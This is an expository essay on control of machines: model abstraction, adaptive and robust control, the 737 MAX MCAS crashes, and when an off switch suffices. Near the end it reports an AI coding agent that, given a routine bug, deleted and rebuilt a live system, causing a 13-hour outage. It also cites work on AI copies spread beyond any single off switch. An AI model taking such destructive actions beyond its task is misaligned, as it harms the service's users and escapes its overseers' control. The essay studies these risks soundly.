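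*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (Reissig, Weber and Rungger, 2015) gives a small example. A machine has two buttons and two hidden starting states. In one state, the first button takes the machine to its finishing state and the second does nothing. In the other, the buttons are swapped. The model merges the two starting states into one and has a button that always finishes in one step. The relation holds because, in each hidden state, one of the real buttons also finishes in one step. But someone who cannot see the hidden state does not know which button that is, and trying one and then the other might take two steps instead of the one step in the model.

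Reissig and colleagues also show that the controller for the real machine may need a record of what has happened so far, even when the controller for the model does not. In practice, the real machine's controller may need to contain the entire model, which can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

They therefore propose a stricter condition, the feedback refinement relation. For every matching pair (x₁, x₂), it requires that

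1. U₂(x₂) ⊆ U₁(x₁), so every input the model offers is available, unchanged, on the machine.
2. R(F₁(x₁, u)) ⊆ F₂(x₂, u) for each such input u, so the model allows for every cell that matches any state the machine might move to.

The three-cell model meets both conditions, and the button machine fails the second. When both conditions hold, the model's controller can run the real machine without being redesigned, as long as it is connected to a sensor that reports the cell. Reissig and colleagues also prove the converse: if every controller that works with the model also works on the machine when connected in this way, the relation must hold. They tried the method on route planning for a self-driving vehicle and on the landing of an aircraft.

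The drawback is that the controller has to apply the same input everywhere in a cell. Calbert and colleagues point out that this is a serious limitation for machines in which small differences grow. Suppose a machine's deviation x from a target becomes 3x + u after each step, where u is the input, and the deviation must stay between −3 and 3 degrees. Two states at opposite ends of a 3-degree cell will be 9 degrees apart after one step, whatever input they share, but the permitted range is only 6 degrees wide. No cell can therefore be wider than 2 degrees. A controller that measures the exact deviation and can apply a large enough input avoids this limitation by setting u to −3x, which returns the machine to its target in one step.

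Calbert and colleagues describe arrangements between these extremes, in which an "interface" between the model's controller and the machine uses the model's input and the real state to choose the real input. A taxi driver similarly turns a passenger's input, "the station", into different steering every day. They prove that each relation they study holds exactly when the corresponding arrangement works for every controller designed for the model. An engineer can therefore start with what the real controller will be able to see and remember, and look for a model that fits.

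### Close enough

It is often enough for the machine to stay close to the model. Roy and colleagues use an approximate version of alternating simulation, which adds the requirement that the outputs of matching states differ by at most a permitted error ε. Because the machine and the model remain in matching states, the errors do not build up over time. A controller that achieves a goal in the model therefore achieves it on the machine to within ε. For example, to keep a real room between 17 and 23 degrees with an ε of half a degree, a designer can look for a controller that keeps the model between 17.5 and 22.5.

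Roy and colleagues tested a tool based on this idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. In another example, the robot's processor sometimes fails to receive sensor readings, and the controller has to slow the robot down or stop it when too many are missing.

For machines described by smooth differential equations, they report that designers who accept a larger model can make ε as small as they like. But the models can grow very quickly. With cells one degree wide, a 6-degree range takes 6 cells for one room, 36 for two rooms and about 60 million for ten. Halving the cell width raises the ten-room figure to about 62 billion. This is one reason engineers who want such guarantees look for descriptions with few variables instead of just dividing every variable more finely.

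### Does a coarser description change what someone controls?

So far the model and the machine have been separate, each with its own inputs. We can also keep the machine and its inputs the same and describe only the outcomes more coarsely. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) developed a framework that shows exactly what happens to control in that case. According to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, traditional models of agency do not allow for switching between levels of description.

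A Cartesian frame is a table. Each row is an option that an agent can choose, each column is a way the environment might be, and each entry is the outcome. If a is an option and e is a state of the environment, a·e is the outcome of the two together. A set S of outcomes is

- ensurable if some option leads to S whatever the environment does (∃a ∀e: a·e ∈ S)
- preventable if some option avoids S whatever the environment does (∃a ∀e: a·e ∉ S)
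- controllable if it is both.

This sense of "controllable" differs from Kalman's. A man who orders the sun to rise can ensure a sunrise, because every option he has leads to one, but he cannot prevent it and so does not control it. Someone with a heater but no air conditioner can ensure that a room is warm, but she cannot ensure that it isn't if the day might be hot. With an air conditioner as well, she can control whether the room is warm.

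We can simplify the table by replacing each outcome with a coarser description of it. *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, a later post in the same series, proves that if a fact can be stated at both levels, such as whether the room is at 20 degrees, it is ensurable in the fine table exactly when it is ensurable in the coarse one. The same is true of controllability. Coarsening changes the entries but keeps the rows and columns, and the fact holds in the same entries as before. So if it holds in every entry of a row at one level, it holds in every entry of that row at the other.

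This is a good reply to the visitor who pointed at the molecules and denied that anyone controlled the room. If the person at the dial controls whether the room is at 20 degrees, she also controls whether the molecules are in one of the enormous number of arrangements at that temperature, though not which one.

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a philosophy paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, describe the step from coarse to fine in much the same way. The agent determines which group of fine outcomes the result will be in, and the environment determines which outcome in that group occurs.

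### The computer that gets hot

A coarser description can change what an agent is able to act on. In an example from *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, an AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. Working out the answer uses energy and heats the AI.

| Option | If the number is prime | If it is not prime |
|---|---|---|
| Work it out and answer correctly | right, hot | right, hot |
| Work it out and answer wrongly | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
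| Say "prime" without thinking | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| Say "not prime" without thinking | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| Waste energy and say "prime" | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| Waste energy and say "not prime" | wrong, hot | right, hot |

In this framework, an agent can observe a fact if it can make any of its choices depend on that fact. More exactly, for any two options, the agent must have an option that gives the same results as the first when the fact holds and as the second when it doesn't.

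Under a coarse description that ignores heat, the AI can observe whether the number is prime. It could say "prime" or "not prime" without thinking, and working out the answer gives the result of the first option when the number is prime and of the second when it is not. Under a finer description that includes heat, no option does this, because the AI would have to answer correctly without heating up, whether or not the number is prime. The AI therefore can't observe whether the number is prime under the finer description, even though both descriptions record that fact. An agent that can observe a fact under a fine description can also observe it under any coarser description that still includes the fact.

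The theorem about control still holds here. The AI can ensure or prevent a right answer, whether or not anyone records the heat. It can also ensure or prevent that it stays cool. But it cannot ensure that it is both right and cool, just as the furnace can set the temperature of the kitchen or the study but not both. Someone using the coarse description would make no mistake about the answers, but might not expect the amount of electricity used.

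### Are the options really the same?

The theorem assumes that the agent has the same options at both levels. This is true by construction in *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, because coarsening a table doesn't change its rows, but it is often false for the models people use. A model usually simplifies the options as well as the outcomes, and may include an option that nobody has in reality.

The machine with two buttons is an example. For someone who cannot see its hidden state, the true table has a row for each button and a column for each hidden state. Neither button ensures that the machine finishes in one step, but the model has a row called "finish" that does. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because coarsening the true table's outcomes would never have added that row. A company's plan may have the same defect if it includes the option "have the staff follow the new procedure" when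 managers can only email the staff about it.

*Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, another post in the series, gives a result for tables with different options. Suppose we can translate each option in table C into an option in table D, and each state of D's environment back into a state of C's, so that the outcomes always agree. Then an agent facing D can ensure everything that an agent facing C can. If C is a model and D is the machine, with the machine's outcomes described in the model's terms, this translation is much like alternating simulation for a single move, with the environment's states as the disturbances.

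Leaving options out of a model is safer than adding options the machine lacks. Garrabrant and colleagues call giving up options "committing", as when a driver rules out a country road. An agent that does this in the same environment can't ensure anything it couldn't ensure before. So a model that omits some of the machine's options can make the machine look less controllable than it is, but not more.

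Even if a person can ensure the same things in a simplified model as in a detailed one, the best choice may not be the same in both. Garrabrant and colleagues connect their framework to a problem raised by the statistician Leonard Savage, who asked what guarantees that the best act in a simplified "small world" is also the best in a more detailed one. Their example of coarsening is a person who likes apples and oranges equally and chocolate more. A description that records only how much the person enjoys the snack loses the difference between the fruits. That loss is harmless here, but if the person were allergic to apples, the difference would matter and the coarse table would not show it.

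The framework also has no probabilities so far. An option that works in 999 columns out of 1,000 does not ensure the outcome, so a person with a very reliable thermostat has no more control, in this sense, than someone guessing. The framework is therefore useful for testing whether a change of description alone can create or destroy control, but poorly suited to measuring how much control anybody has.

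### Merging the parts of a network

Toller, Tribastone and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse-graining Complex Networks for Control Equivalence*, apply the idea of meshing to networks with inputs. They sort the nodes of a linear network into groups and keep track only of each group's total. If A is the table of influences between nodes, L the table that adds up each group, and L̄ the table that spreads a total evenly over its group, the grouping works when

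LA = LAL̄L.

This means every node in a group has the same total influence on each group, so moving some of a group's total from one member to another does not affect how the totals change.

In their example, nodes 2 and 3 each affect node 1 with strength ½, while node 1 affects node 2 with strength ¼ and node 3 with strength ½. Nodes 2 and 3 can share a group because they have the same effect on node 1, even though node 1 affects them differently. Their total, y, follows the equation y′ = ¾x₁ + u₁ + u₂, and node 1 follows x₁′ = ½y. If node 3 affected node 1 with strength 0.4 instead, y would no longer be enough to predict node 1.

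Toller and colleagues prove that a grouping meets the condition if and only if, for every goal that depends only on the groups' totals, the best achievable result is the same in the small network as in the original. They can also recover the inputs for the original network. In the example, u₁ must be between 1 and 2 and u₂ between 3 and 4, so their sum must be between 4 and 6. If the best sum at some moment is 5, the inputs can be 1.5 and 3.5.

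Their algorithm starts with a rough grouping and splits groups until the condition holds, much like splitting the readings of the whole-degree display. They ran it on dozens of real networks, using Liu and colleagues' method to place the inputs.

| Network | Nodes | Groups | Inputs before grouping | Inputs after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads in the Chicago region | 12,980 | 12,969 | 215 | 215 |
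| Neurons of *C. elegans* | 298 | 264 | 49 | 17 |
| Trust among users of Epinions | 75,880 | 37,651 | 41,627 | 7,450 |
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 1,983 | 4,282 | 1,829 |
| Votes among Wikipedia users | 7,116 | 2,321 | 4,736 | 3 |
| *E. coli* (one of two maps) | 420 | 40 | 314 | 2 |

The simplified *E. coli* network has two inputs, but each is the sum of many inputs in the original, and a controller still has to deliver a share to each of the 314 nodes. Grouping the nodes makes it much easier to calculate what to do, but doesn't reduce the number of places where a controller has to act. It also gives up control over differences within a group. Someone who needs to control those differences has to put the nodes concerned in separate groups from the start, which may leave little to merge. Even without that requirement, a network may have almost nothing to merge, as the road network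 shows.

Checking the condition requires a complete map of the fine network, which nobody has for many networks. Doctors use implants to steer the brains of people with epilepsy away from seizures, but brain scans show connections between regions, not between individual neurons. Ghoroghchian, Anguluri and colleagues (2022), in *Controllability of Coarsely Measured Networked Linear Dynamical Systems*, study what can be learned from such coarse data about how easy the fine network is to control. They use average controllability, the sum of the diagonal entries of the controllability gramian, to compare how well inputs to different groups of nodes can steer the whole network.

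If the fine network consists of communities, and the chance of a link between two nodes depends only on which communities they belong to, one way to estimate controllability is to treat the coarse data as if they described a small network. The error shrinks to zero if the fine network is large and dense enough, the measurements cover enough of it in a balanced way, and each measurement stays within one community. If the measurements mix communities too much, the error may remain however large the network is.

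Suppose, for example, that a network of eight nodes has communities of three, four and one members, and an instrument measures the nodes in neighbouring pairs. The first and third pairs each lie inside one community, but the second and fourth each combine nodes from two, so their readings describe neither community properly. Ghoroghchian and colleagues also tried estimating the communities from the coarse data and calculating controllability from those estimates. This worked better than the simpler method when the measurements did not line up with the communities, but sometimes worse when they did.

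They expect the conditions to hold roughly in many real networks, because nearby nodes tend to form communities and instruments tend to measure nearby nodes together. This is plausible for brain regions and power grids. But how closely a particular brain fits the assumption depends on its individual connections, which the scans do not show.

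## How can control that looks complete fail underneath?

In the two-room house, the furnace could not affect the difference between the kitchen and the study, but this did little harm because the difference shrank by itself. Suppose a builder now installs a heat pump between the rooms and connects it backwards, so that it carries heat from the cooler room to the warmer one, and does so faster the larger the gap. The temperatures above the outdoor level then follow

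x₁′ = −x₁ + 0.55(x₁ − x₂) + u = −0.45x₁ − 0.55x₂ + u
x₂′ = −x₂ + 0.55(x₂ − x₁) + u = −0.55x₁ − 0.45x₂ + u.

The pump only moves heat around, so the average still follows m′ = −m + u. If it is 0 degrees outside, a constant setting of u = 20 holds the average at 20 indefinitely. The difference d = x₁ − x₂ now follows d′ = 0.1d. Leakage through the walls shrinks it at a rate of 1, but the pump widens it at a rate of 1.1, so it grows like e^(0.1t). If one unit of time is six hours, an initial gap of a tenth of a degree grows as follows.

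| Days | Units of time | Kitchen | Study | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.05 | 19.95 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 7.5 | 30 | 21.0 | 19.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 40 | 22.7 | 17.3 | 20 |
| 12.5 | 50 | 27.4 | 12.6 | 20 |

Someone who checks only the average and the furnace will notice nothing, because neither changes. The average also passes the tests from earlier sections, since it is output-controllable and has exact dynamics of its own. Those tests concern only the average, so they don't detect a problem elsewhere in the system.

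This house is not stabilisable. A linear system is stabilisable if some way of choosing inputs in response to its state brings it back to rest from any starting point. It need not be controllable, but any part of the state that the input cannot affect must decay to zero by itself. The test is whether the matrix [λI − A, B] has rank n for every growth rate λ of the system that is not negative. The rates here are −1 for the average and 0.1 for the difference. At λ = 0.1, every entry of λI − A is 0.55 and both entries of B are 1, so the rank is 1 instead of 2 and the house fails the test. If the pump's strength were 0.45 instead of 0.55, the difference would shrink at a rate of 0.1 and the house would pass, although the average would behave exactly as before.

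Sensing has a matching requirement called detectability. Any part of the state that the readings do not reveal must die out by itself. A second thermometer would make this house detectable but not stabilisable, because no furnace setting narrows the gap. To stabilise it, the person needs an electrician or another input, such as a small electric heater in the study.

### Shaking the parts the model leaves out

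A controller can also cause the trouble itself, by disturbing parts of a machine that its designer left out of the model. Balas (1978), in *Feedback control of flexible systems*, studied this in flexible structures such as beams and plates. These vibrate in modes, each with its own shape and frequency. A guitar string, for example, can swing as a single arc or as two halves that move in opposite directions. In theory a flexible structure has infinitely many modes, but a controller can model only a few.

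NASA later paid for a study of a proposed satellite that would collect solar power and beam it to Earth as microwaves. *SPS Flexible System Control Assessment Analysis* (Balas, 1981) explains why the satellite's designers could not simply model more modes of vibration. Such structures might be up to 100 kilometres long, with many vibrations slower than one cycle per second and very little natural damping. The more modes the on-board computer has to calculate, the later its commands arrive, and a late command can strengthen a vibration it was meant to weaken.

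The designer models only the modes that matter most, but the rest remain in the structure. A sensor measures the movement of one spot, to which all the modes contribute. The contribution of the omitted modes is called "observation spillover". The computer compares the reading with its reduced model and signals an actuator to push. The push excites all the modes, and its effect on the omitted ones is called "control spillover". The sensor then picks up their new movement, which creates a feedback loop around modes that the controller was not designed to handle.

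A beam rests on a support at each end, with a speed sensor a quarter of the way along and an actuator three quarters of the way along. In the slowest vibration, the whole beam bows up and down, so both spots move in the same direction. A controller can damp this vibration by pushing down at the actuator whenever the sensor is moving up. In the next vibration, the beam forms an S, and the two spots move in opposite directions. When the sensor is moving up, the actuator's spot is already moving down, so the same rule pushes it further down and adds energy to the vibration.

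In an ideal beam, the feedback affects the S twice as strongly as the bow. If it removes an extra 5% of the bow's size each second, it adds about 10% to the S. With natural damping of 1% per second, an S-shaped vibration of one millimetre grows to roughly 20 centimetres in a minute.

Chen (1982), in *Direct Output Feedback Control of Large Flexible Spacecraft*, shows that this kind of instability needs both types of spillover. If the sensor does not pick up the dropped modes, the controller still shakes them, but they die away naturally, so the structure remains stable but points less accurately. One remedy is to remove the dropped modes from the readings. Balas considered filtering them out by frequency, but warned that a filter also shifts the timing of the signal, which can be as harmful as the spillover. In *Observer-based modal control of flexible systems using distributed sensing* (2001),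 high-speed video recorded the shape of an entire flexible robot arm, and a program separated the modes by shape instead of by frequency.

Chen's own remedy is to put each sensor at the same place as its actuator. If the actuator always pushes against the motion of the spot it is touching, it takes energy out of every mode that moves that spot, whether or not anyone knows the mode exists. Chen's proof follows the total energy V of the structure, including energy stored as if the feedback were extra springs. If y lists the displacements, D describes the natural damping and B₁ the damping that the feedback adds, then

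V′ = −y′ᵀ(D + B₁)y′,

which is never positive. The energy can only fall, however many modes the designer left out. Long delays could spoil this, since a push that comes late enough goes with the motion instead of against it, although Chen extends the result to some simple kinds of lag. It is also a guarantee of stability and not of accuracy, because the dropped modes still disturb the ones the designer cares about.

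### Controllers that tune themselves

An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, so it seems well suited to a machine that the designer has modeled poorly. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive methods were stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the machine's complexity. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) examines what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong.

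In the main example, the designer models the machine as taking about a second to respond. The real machine also has a part the model omits, which delays slow signals by about an eighth of a second. The model is stable at any feedback gain (the size of the correction per unit of error), but the real machine becomes unstable above a gain of about 17. It then oscillates about 2.6 times a second, because at that frequency the delays make each correction push the machine in the direction it is already moving.

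The adaptive controller can drift to a gain of 17, which nobody would choose for this machine. It changes each setting at a rate equal to the error e multiplied by a signal w from the machine, such as its output. Suppose a disturbance makes both e and w oscillate at the same frequency, so that e = a sin(ωt + φ) and w = b + c sin ωt. Their product averages ½ac cos φ, which is usually not zero, so the setting drifts at that average rate for as long as the disturbance lasts.

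Rohrs and colleagues ran simulations with a constant target of 2 and a disturbance of size 0.5 that repeated about 1.3 times a second. The output appeared to settle into a small, regular wobble, but the gain kept drifting, and after several minutes the machine became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect. A weaker disturbance only postponed the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that disturbance makes the machine last four times as long.

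In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that engineers could not use existing adaptive methods with confidence in practice. The 1985 version limits this conclusion to the methods as published, on machines with unmodelled dynamics. This narrows the conclusion less than it seems to, because according to both versions every physical system has unmodelled dynamics.

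Karl Johan Åström explained the failure differently in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. A constant target provides enough information to determine one setting, but the controller was adjusting two. Many pairs of settings fit the data equally well, and the disturbance pushed the controller along this line of pairs until it reached a dangerous one. Åström recommended varying the target slowly and strongly enough to determine both settings, or switching the adaptation off when the data are poor. His account explains the drift well, but Rohrs and colleagues had already answered that a varied target helps only if it is strong enough to overwhelm the disturbance, and that even then the controller may tolerate only an extremely small modelling error. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later proved in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that an adaptive controller can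 be robust if it keeps its settings inside a fixed boundary. Their proof covers linear machines whose whole state can be measured.

### The best controller for one model

A controller can be fragile even if its settings never change. In the 1970s, many engineers designed controllers by writing down a linear model with random noise, choosing penalties for errors and effort, and calculating the controller with the lowest expected penalty. When such a controller can measure the whole state, it is guaranteed to remain stable as long as the actuator pushes more than half as hard as in the model, with no upper limit. Usually, though, the controller has to estimate the state from noisy readings, and John Doyle showed in 1978 that no safety margin is then guaranteed.

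His example is an unstable machine with two state variables. Let m be the strength of the real actuator divided by its strength in the model. The machine with its optimal controller can be stable only if

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df),

where f depends on the cost of errors relative to effort, d depends on how noisy the machine is, and both are greater than 4. The upper limit is therefore always below 1.0625. If d and f are both 10, an actuator that pushes 1% too hard makes the machine unstable, and larger values reduce the margin as far as one likes. The machine itself is not to blame. A simple controller that responds to the error, its running total and its rate of change can stay stable however much too hard the actuator pushes.

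The calculation is correct, and the controller is the best one for the model. But the calculation assumes the model is exact, so it does not factor in whether a controller would also work on a slightly different machine.

### Designing for the worst case

Robust control, which engineers developed largely in response to such failures, replaces the single model with a family of possible machines. The designer states how wrong the model might be at each frequency ω, as a fraction ℓ(ω) of the model's own response, and then looks for one controller that works for the whole family. If whatever the model omits is stable in itself, the controller keeps every machine in the family stable when

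ℓ(ω) × |T(ω)| < 1 at every frequency,

where |T(ω)| is the share of an oscillation in the target that appears in the output of the model under control. The controller must follow fast changes only weakly if the model might be badly wrong about them.

In the example from Rohrs and colleagues, a fixed gain of 5 gives |T(ω)| = 10/√(ω² + 121). At the frequency of the dangerous oscillation, this allows the model to be wrong by up to 195% of its own response. The real error there is 113%, so the machine is stable, as is any other machine whose error stays within the limits at every frequency. Raising the gain to 15 cuts the share of a lasting disturbance that remains in the output from 9% to about 3%, but it also lowers the allowable error to 116%, so the designer has to give up some accuracy to tolerate more model error.

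All this depends on a bound, which is a claim about the real machine and so has to come from physics or from tests, and tests cover only the conditions someone thought to try. Without a bound, the designer can still prove things about the family, but doesn't know whether the machine belongs to it. If a structure exceeds the calculated limits on spillover, Balas advises redesigning the controller or adding compensation, and otherwise using it with caution. Rohrs and colleagues accepted adaptive control only where engineers could guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller already known to be stable.

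Sometimes the designer can rely on a different fact instead of the bound. Chen's sensors and actuators work however large the omitted modes are, because the designer knows the direction in which the feedback acts on those modes. Responding weakly to everything is also fairly safe for a machine that is stable when left alone, but it doesn't work for a stick balanced on a palm, which falls if the hand does too little.

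A bound can also hold without covering the parts of the machine that fail. In the house with the reversed heat pump, the model of the average temperature is exact, so ℓ is zero and the inequality holds for any gain. Textbook methods avoid this by first requiring that disturbances in every hidden part of the machine die out. Checking that requires a model that includes those parts.

### Five seconds

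People who operate machines also work from simplified models, and in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes the pilots' model left out a piece of software called MCAS. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes how it worked. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added MCAS to push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor reported that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. A reading from one of the aircraft's two sensors was enough. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading continued, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

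On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Soon after take-off, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew raised it with their switches, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and MCAS does not operate while the flaps are extended. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every push, but the last few only partly. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, and all 189 people on board died.

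The crew's switches worked every time, and the crew could raise the nose whenever they chose. On a coarse description, this looks like control of the aircraft's pitch, but the crew needed to know why the nose kept going down. According to The Independent, the Indonesian investigators' final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that the aircraft's manuals and pilot training did not mention MCAS, and that this made the problem hard to diagnose.

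A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight, and landed safely. After several nose-down movements, the captain turned off electric power to the stabiliser with two cutout switches. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off for good. The Independent reports that a third pilot, travelling as a passenger in the cockpit, helped resolve the problem.

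Airlines had received instructions for this situation before Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019. The flight's left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain only partly corrected the first nose-down movement, and a second began five seconds after he let go of his switches. The crew then appear to have used the cutout switches. These stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric switches on the control wheel while the stabiliser was still in a nose-down position, so the pilots had to keep pulling to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric corrections about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that someone had restored the power. Five seconds after those corrections, MCAS moved the stabiliser again and the aircraft began to dive. All 157 people on board died.

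Boeing's model of the pilots was also simplified. Boeing assumed that they would quickly recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and respond with the usual procedure. To test how dangerous a malfunction would be, it moved the stabiliser in a flight simulator as MCAS would, without simulating the cause. A faulty sensor that sets off MCAS also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall, and brings up warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator faced none of these warnings. None of the three real crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

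Investigators disagree about how much control the Ethiopian crew still had. Ethiopia's final report, summarised in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, names the repeated MCAS commands as the probable cause. NTSB (2023) objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the agency had also told the Ethiopian investigators that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. That may well be true, and the earlier Lion Air crew did recover, but it shows only that a successful sequence of inputs existed. Control as Shepherd and Chin and colleagues define it also requires reliability, and two of the three crews who faced the fault failed to recover.

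Boeing's repair changed both the machine and the pilots' knowledge of it. Boeing said MCAS would now operate only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never push harder than a pilot could overcome with the control column. Boeing also updated the manuals and training.

### What the missing details did

Every controller ignores some details, which is safe when they don't affect the variable being controlled and nobody cares about them. The person at the thermostat can ignore how the air's molecules are arranged for both reasons. Each failure above broke one of these conditions. The dropped vibrations, the eighth of a second of delay and the five-second rule all affected the variable the controller was trying to hold. The temperature gap between the rooms never affected the average, but it mattered to the people in the study because they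 were cold.

Such a failure is hard to notice from the controlled variable alone. The average stayed at 20, the adaptive controller's output settled into a steady wobble, and the nose of the aircraft came up whenever the crew pressed the switch. The beam is a partial exception, because its sensor picks up the growing vibration. But a designer who mistakes this for the vibration in the model will probably turn up the gain, and the S-shaped vibration will grow faster.

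Measuring quantities that the controller is not trying to hold can therefore give early warning of a failure. Anyone who had plotted the adaptive controller's gain would have seen it drifting for minutes before the output changed, and could have switched the adaptation off. In the house, thermometers that could detect a gap of half a degree would show it after four days, more than a week before it reached 15 degrees, which leaves plenty of time to have someone rewire the pump. A warning helps much less when the controller has only seconds to work out what it means, as the crew of flight 610 did each time the nose went down.

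## Is partial control still control?

Hardly anyone has full control of a machine. A driver cannot stop a car instantly on ice, and the person at the heating dial cannot warm the study without warming the kitchen, but both still have some control. Control is partial when it covers only some outcomes, holds only in some conditions, or is not fully reliable. Whether partial control is enough depends on which outcomes and conditions it leaves out and how often it fails.

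### Ways of having less than full control

Control can be partial because the controller has fewer outcomes to choose from. With one furnace and two identical rooms, a person can control the average temperature but not the difference between the rooms. That limit doesn't weaken her control of the average. Her control is partial only relative to everything she might want to control.

Control may also work from some starting conditions and fail from others. Suppose someone balances a stick whose lean, x, grows by itself, while the hand can push back only with limited strength:

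x′ = x + u, where u is between −1 and 1.

This system passes Kalman's test, which puts no limit on the input. When the input is limited, the person can still recover from a lean of 0.9. Her hardest push makes x′ = −0.1, so the stick starts to come back, and it is upright after about 2.3 units of time. From a lean of 1.1, the same push makes x′ = 0.1, so she can only slow the fall. Someone who had practised only with small leans would not know about the limit.

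The longer control has to last, the more reliable it has to be each day. If a heating system keeps a house in range on 99% of days, and failures on different days are independent, the chance of a whole year without a failure is about 2.6%. To get through the year with 95% probability, the system would have to work on 99.986% of days. So "she controls the temperature" can be true of a single day without being true of the whole year. Control can also be perfectly reliable but brief. In the house where the study leaks more heat, the furnace could bring the two rooms to 19 and 21 degrees but could not keep them there.

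A person may also be able to stop a machine without being able to steer it. A train passenger with an emergency brake can halt the train but cannot choose where it goes. She can ensure that the train stops, but she cannot prevent it from stopping, because a red signal may stop it anyway. Garrabrant's definition of control requires both abilities, so by that definition she does not control even whether the train is moving. Dennett's definition gives her a little control, since she can put the train into one of its states whenever she wants. Dennett's definition is more useful here, because a passenger who fears a collision does not need to be able to keep the train going.

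### Direct, indirect and robust control

In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) describes control as more or less direct and more or less robust. Someone who turns a steering wheel controls a car's direction directly, while someone who instructs a chauffeur controls it indirectly. Control is robust if it holds across a wide range of circumstances, which is close to what Shepherd calls wide control.

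Limited starting conditions and low reliability both make control less robust, but indirectness does not in itself. A person who sets a thermostat controls the gas valve only indirectly, but she will hold the temperature much better than someone who works the valve by hand and must stop to sleep. Indirect control is easy to confuse with unreliable control because the two often occur together. In another of Nyholm's examples, people cannot will themselves into a good mood, but they can try to improve their mood with jazz, a run in the forest or a cup of hot chocolate. That control is indirect and also often fails.

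Nyholm lists five aspects of control: whether the thing follows a person's values or instructions, whether the person understands it, whether they can monitor it, how precisely and how often they can intervene, and whether they can change or stop it. These are often split among several people. In the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's engineers understood MCAS and the pilots had the switches. Together they had most of what control of the aircraft required, but the engineers were not in the cockpit to help the pilots.

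Nyholm thinks more control is not always better. If an AI system works as an extension of its user, controlling it resembles self-control, which may be good in itself. But wanting complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a person could symbolise one person's control of another, even if the robot has no mind. Losing control of such a robot could also be dangerous, so Nyholm recommends not giving robots a human form without a very strong reason.

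This dilemma is weaker if people want considerable rather than complete control. The taxi passenger does not want to choose every lane, and if she had to, she might as well drive. Someone who dictated every word of a chatbot's answer would have no use for the chatbot. People also accept a good deal of control by others within a role. A head chef decides which dishes a cook prepares but not what the cook does outside work, and a humanlike robot under that kind of control might not symbolise anything objectionable. Nyholm could reply that the cook, unlike the robot, is free to resign.

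### When is an off switch enough?

An off switch is attractive because using it takes almost no understanding of the machine. It is enough only if the machine is safe once stopped, someone notices the problem in time, and nobody needs the machine to keep running.

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. Once it has stopped, the metal stays still, and the owner loses at most an afternoon's work. It is harder to notice a problem in time to stop the lathe. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, the metal turns about 12 times in the half second a worker might take to react to a caught sleeve, so lathes need guards as well as switches.

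An aircraft in flight fails the first condition. If the pilots shut down the engines at cruising height, they must glide the aircraft to a landing within perhaps half an hour, so they still need the kind of control that the switch was supposed to replace. They can safely turn off a part of the aircraft, such as the autopilot, because they can do that part's work themselves. Even this can go wrong if the switch also removes something the pilots need, as the cutout switches on the 737 MAX did.

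Whether it is safe to stop a machine can also depend on when it is stopped. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in December 2025 in which Amazon's cloud business gave an AI coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent deleted the live system and rebuilt it, which caused a 13-hour outage. Stopping the agent after it had deleted the system but before it had rebuilt it would have left the service down, with no agent to restore it.

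Dependence usually builds up slowly. Suppose a hospital starts to schedule its operations with an AI system. In the first week, the staff can turn it off and go back to the whiteboard. Ten years later, the staff can still turn it off, but nobody who used the whiteboard works there any more, so doing so means cancelling operations.

A machine's success can also make people slower to notice problems. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, operators review the agents' work less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over decisions without meaning to. So a machine that works well for years may weaken two of the three conditions at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also lists dependence and detection among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough, and adds distribution. If copies of a system run on many computers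 with different owners, no single switch can turn them all off.

### What happens to the outcomes nobody specified?

A person who controls only a few outcomes may hope that the others will take care of themselves. In the ordinary two-room house they do, because the difference between the rooms shrinks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a case in which they do not, because a machine produces what people asked for by using up what they did not mention. Their model, in which a "robot" stands for any AI agent, makes these assumptions:

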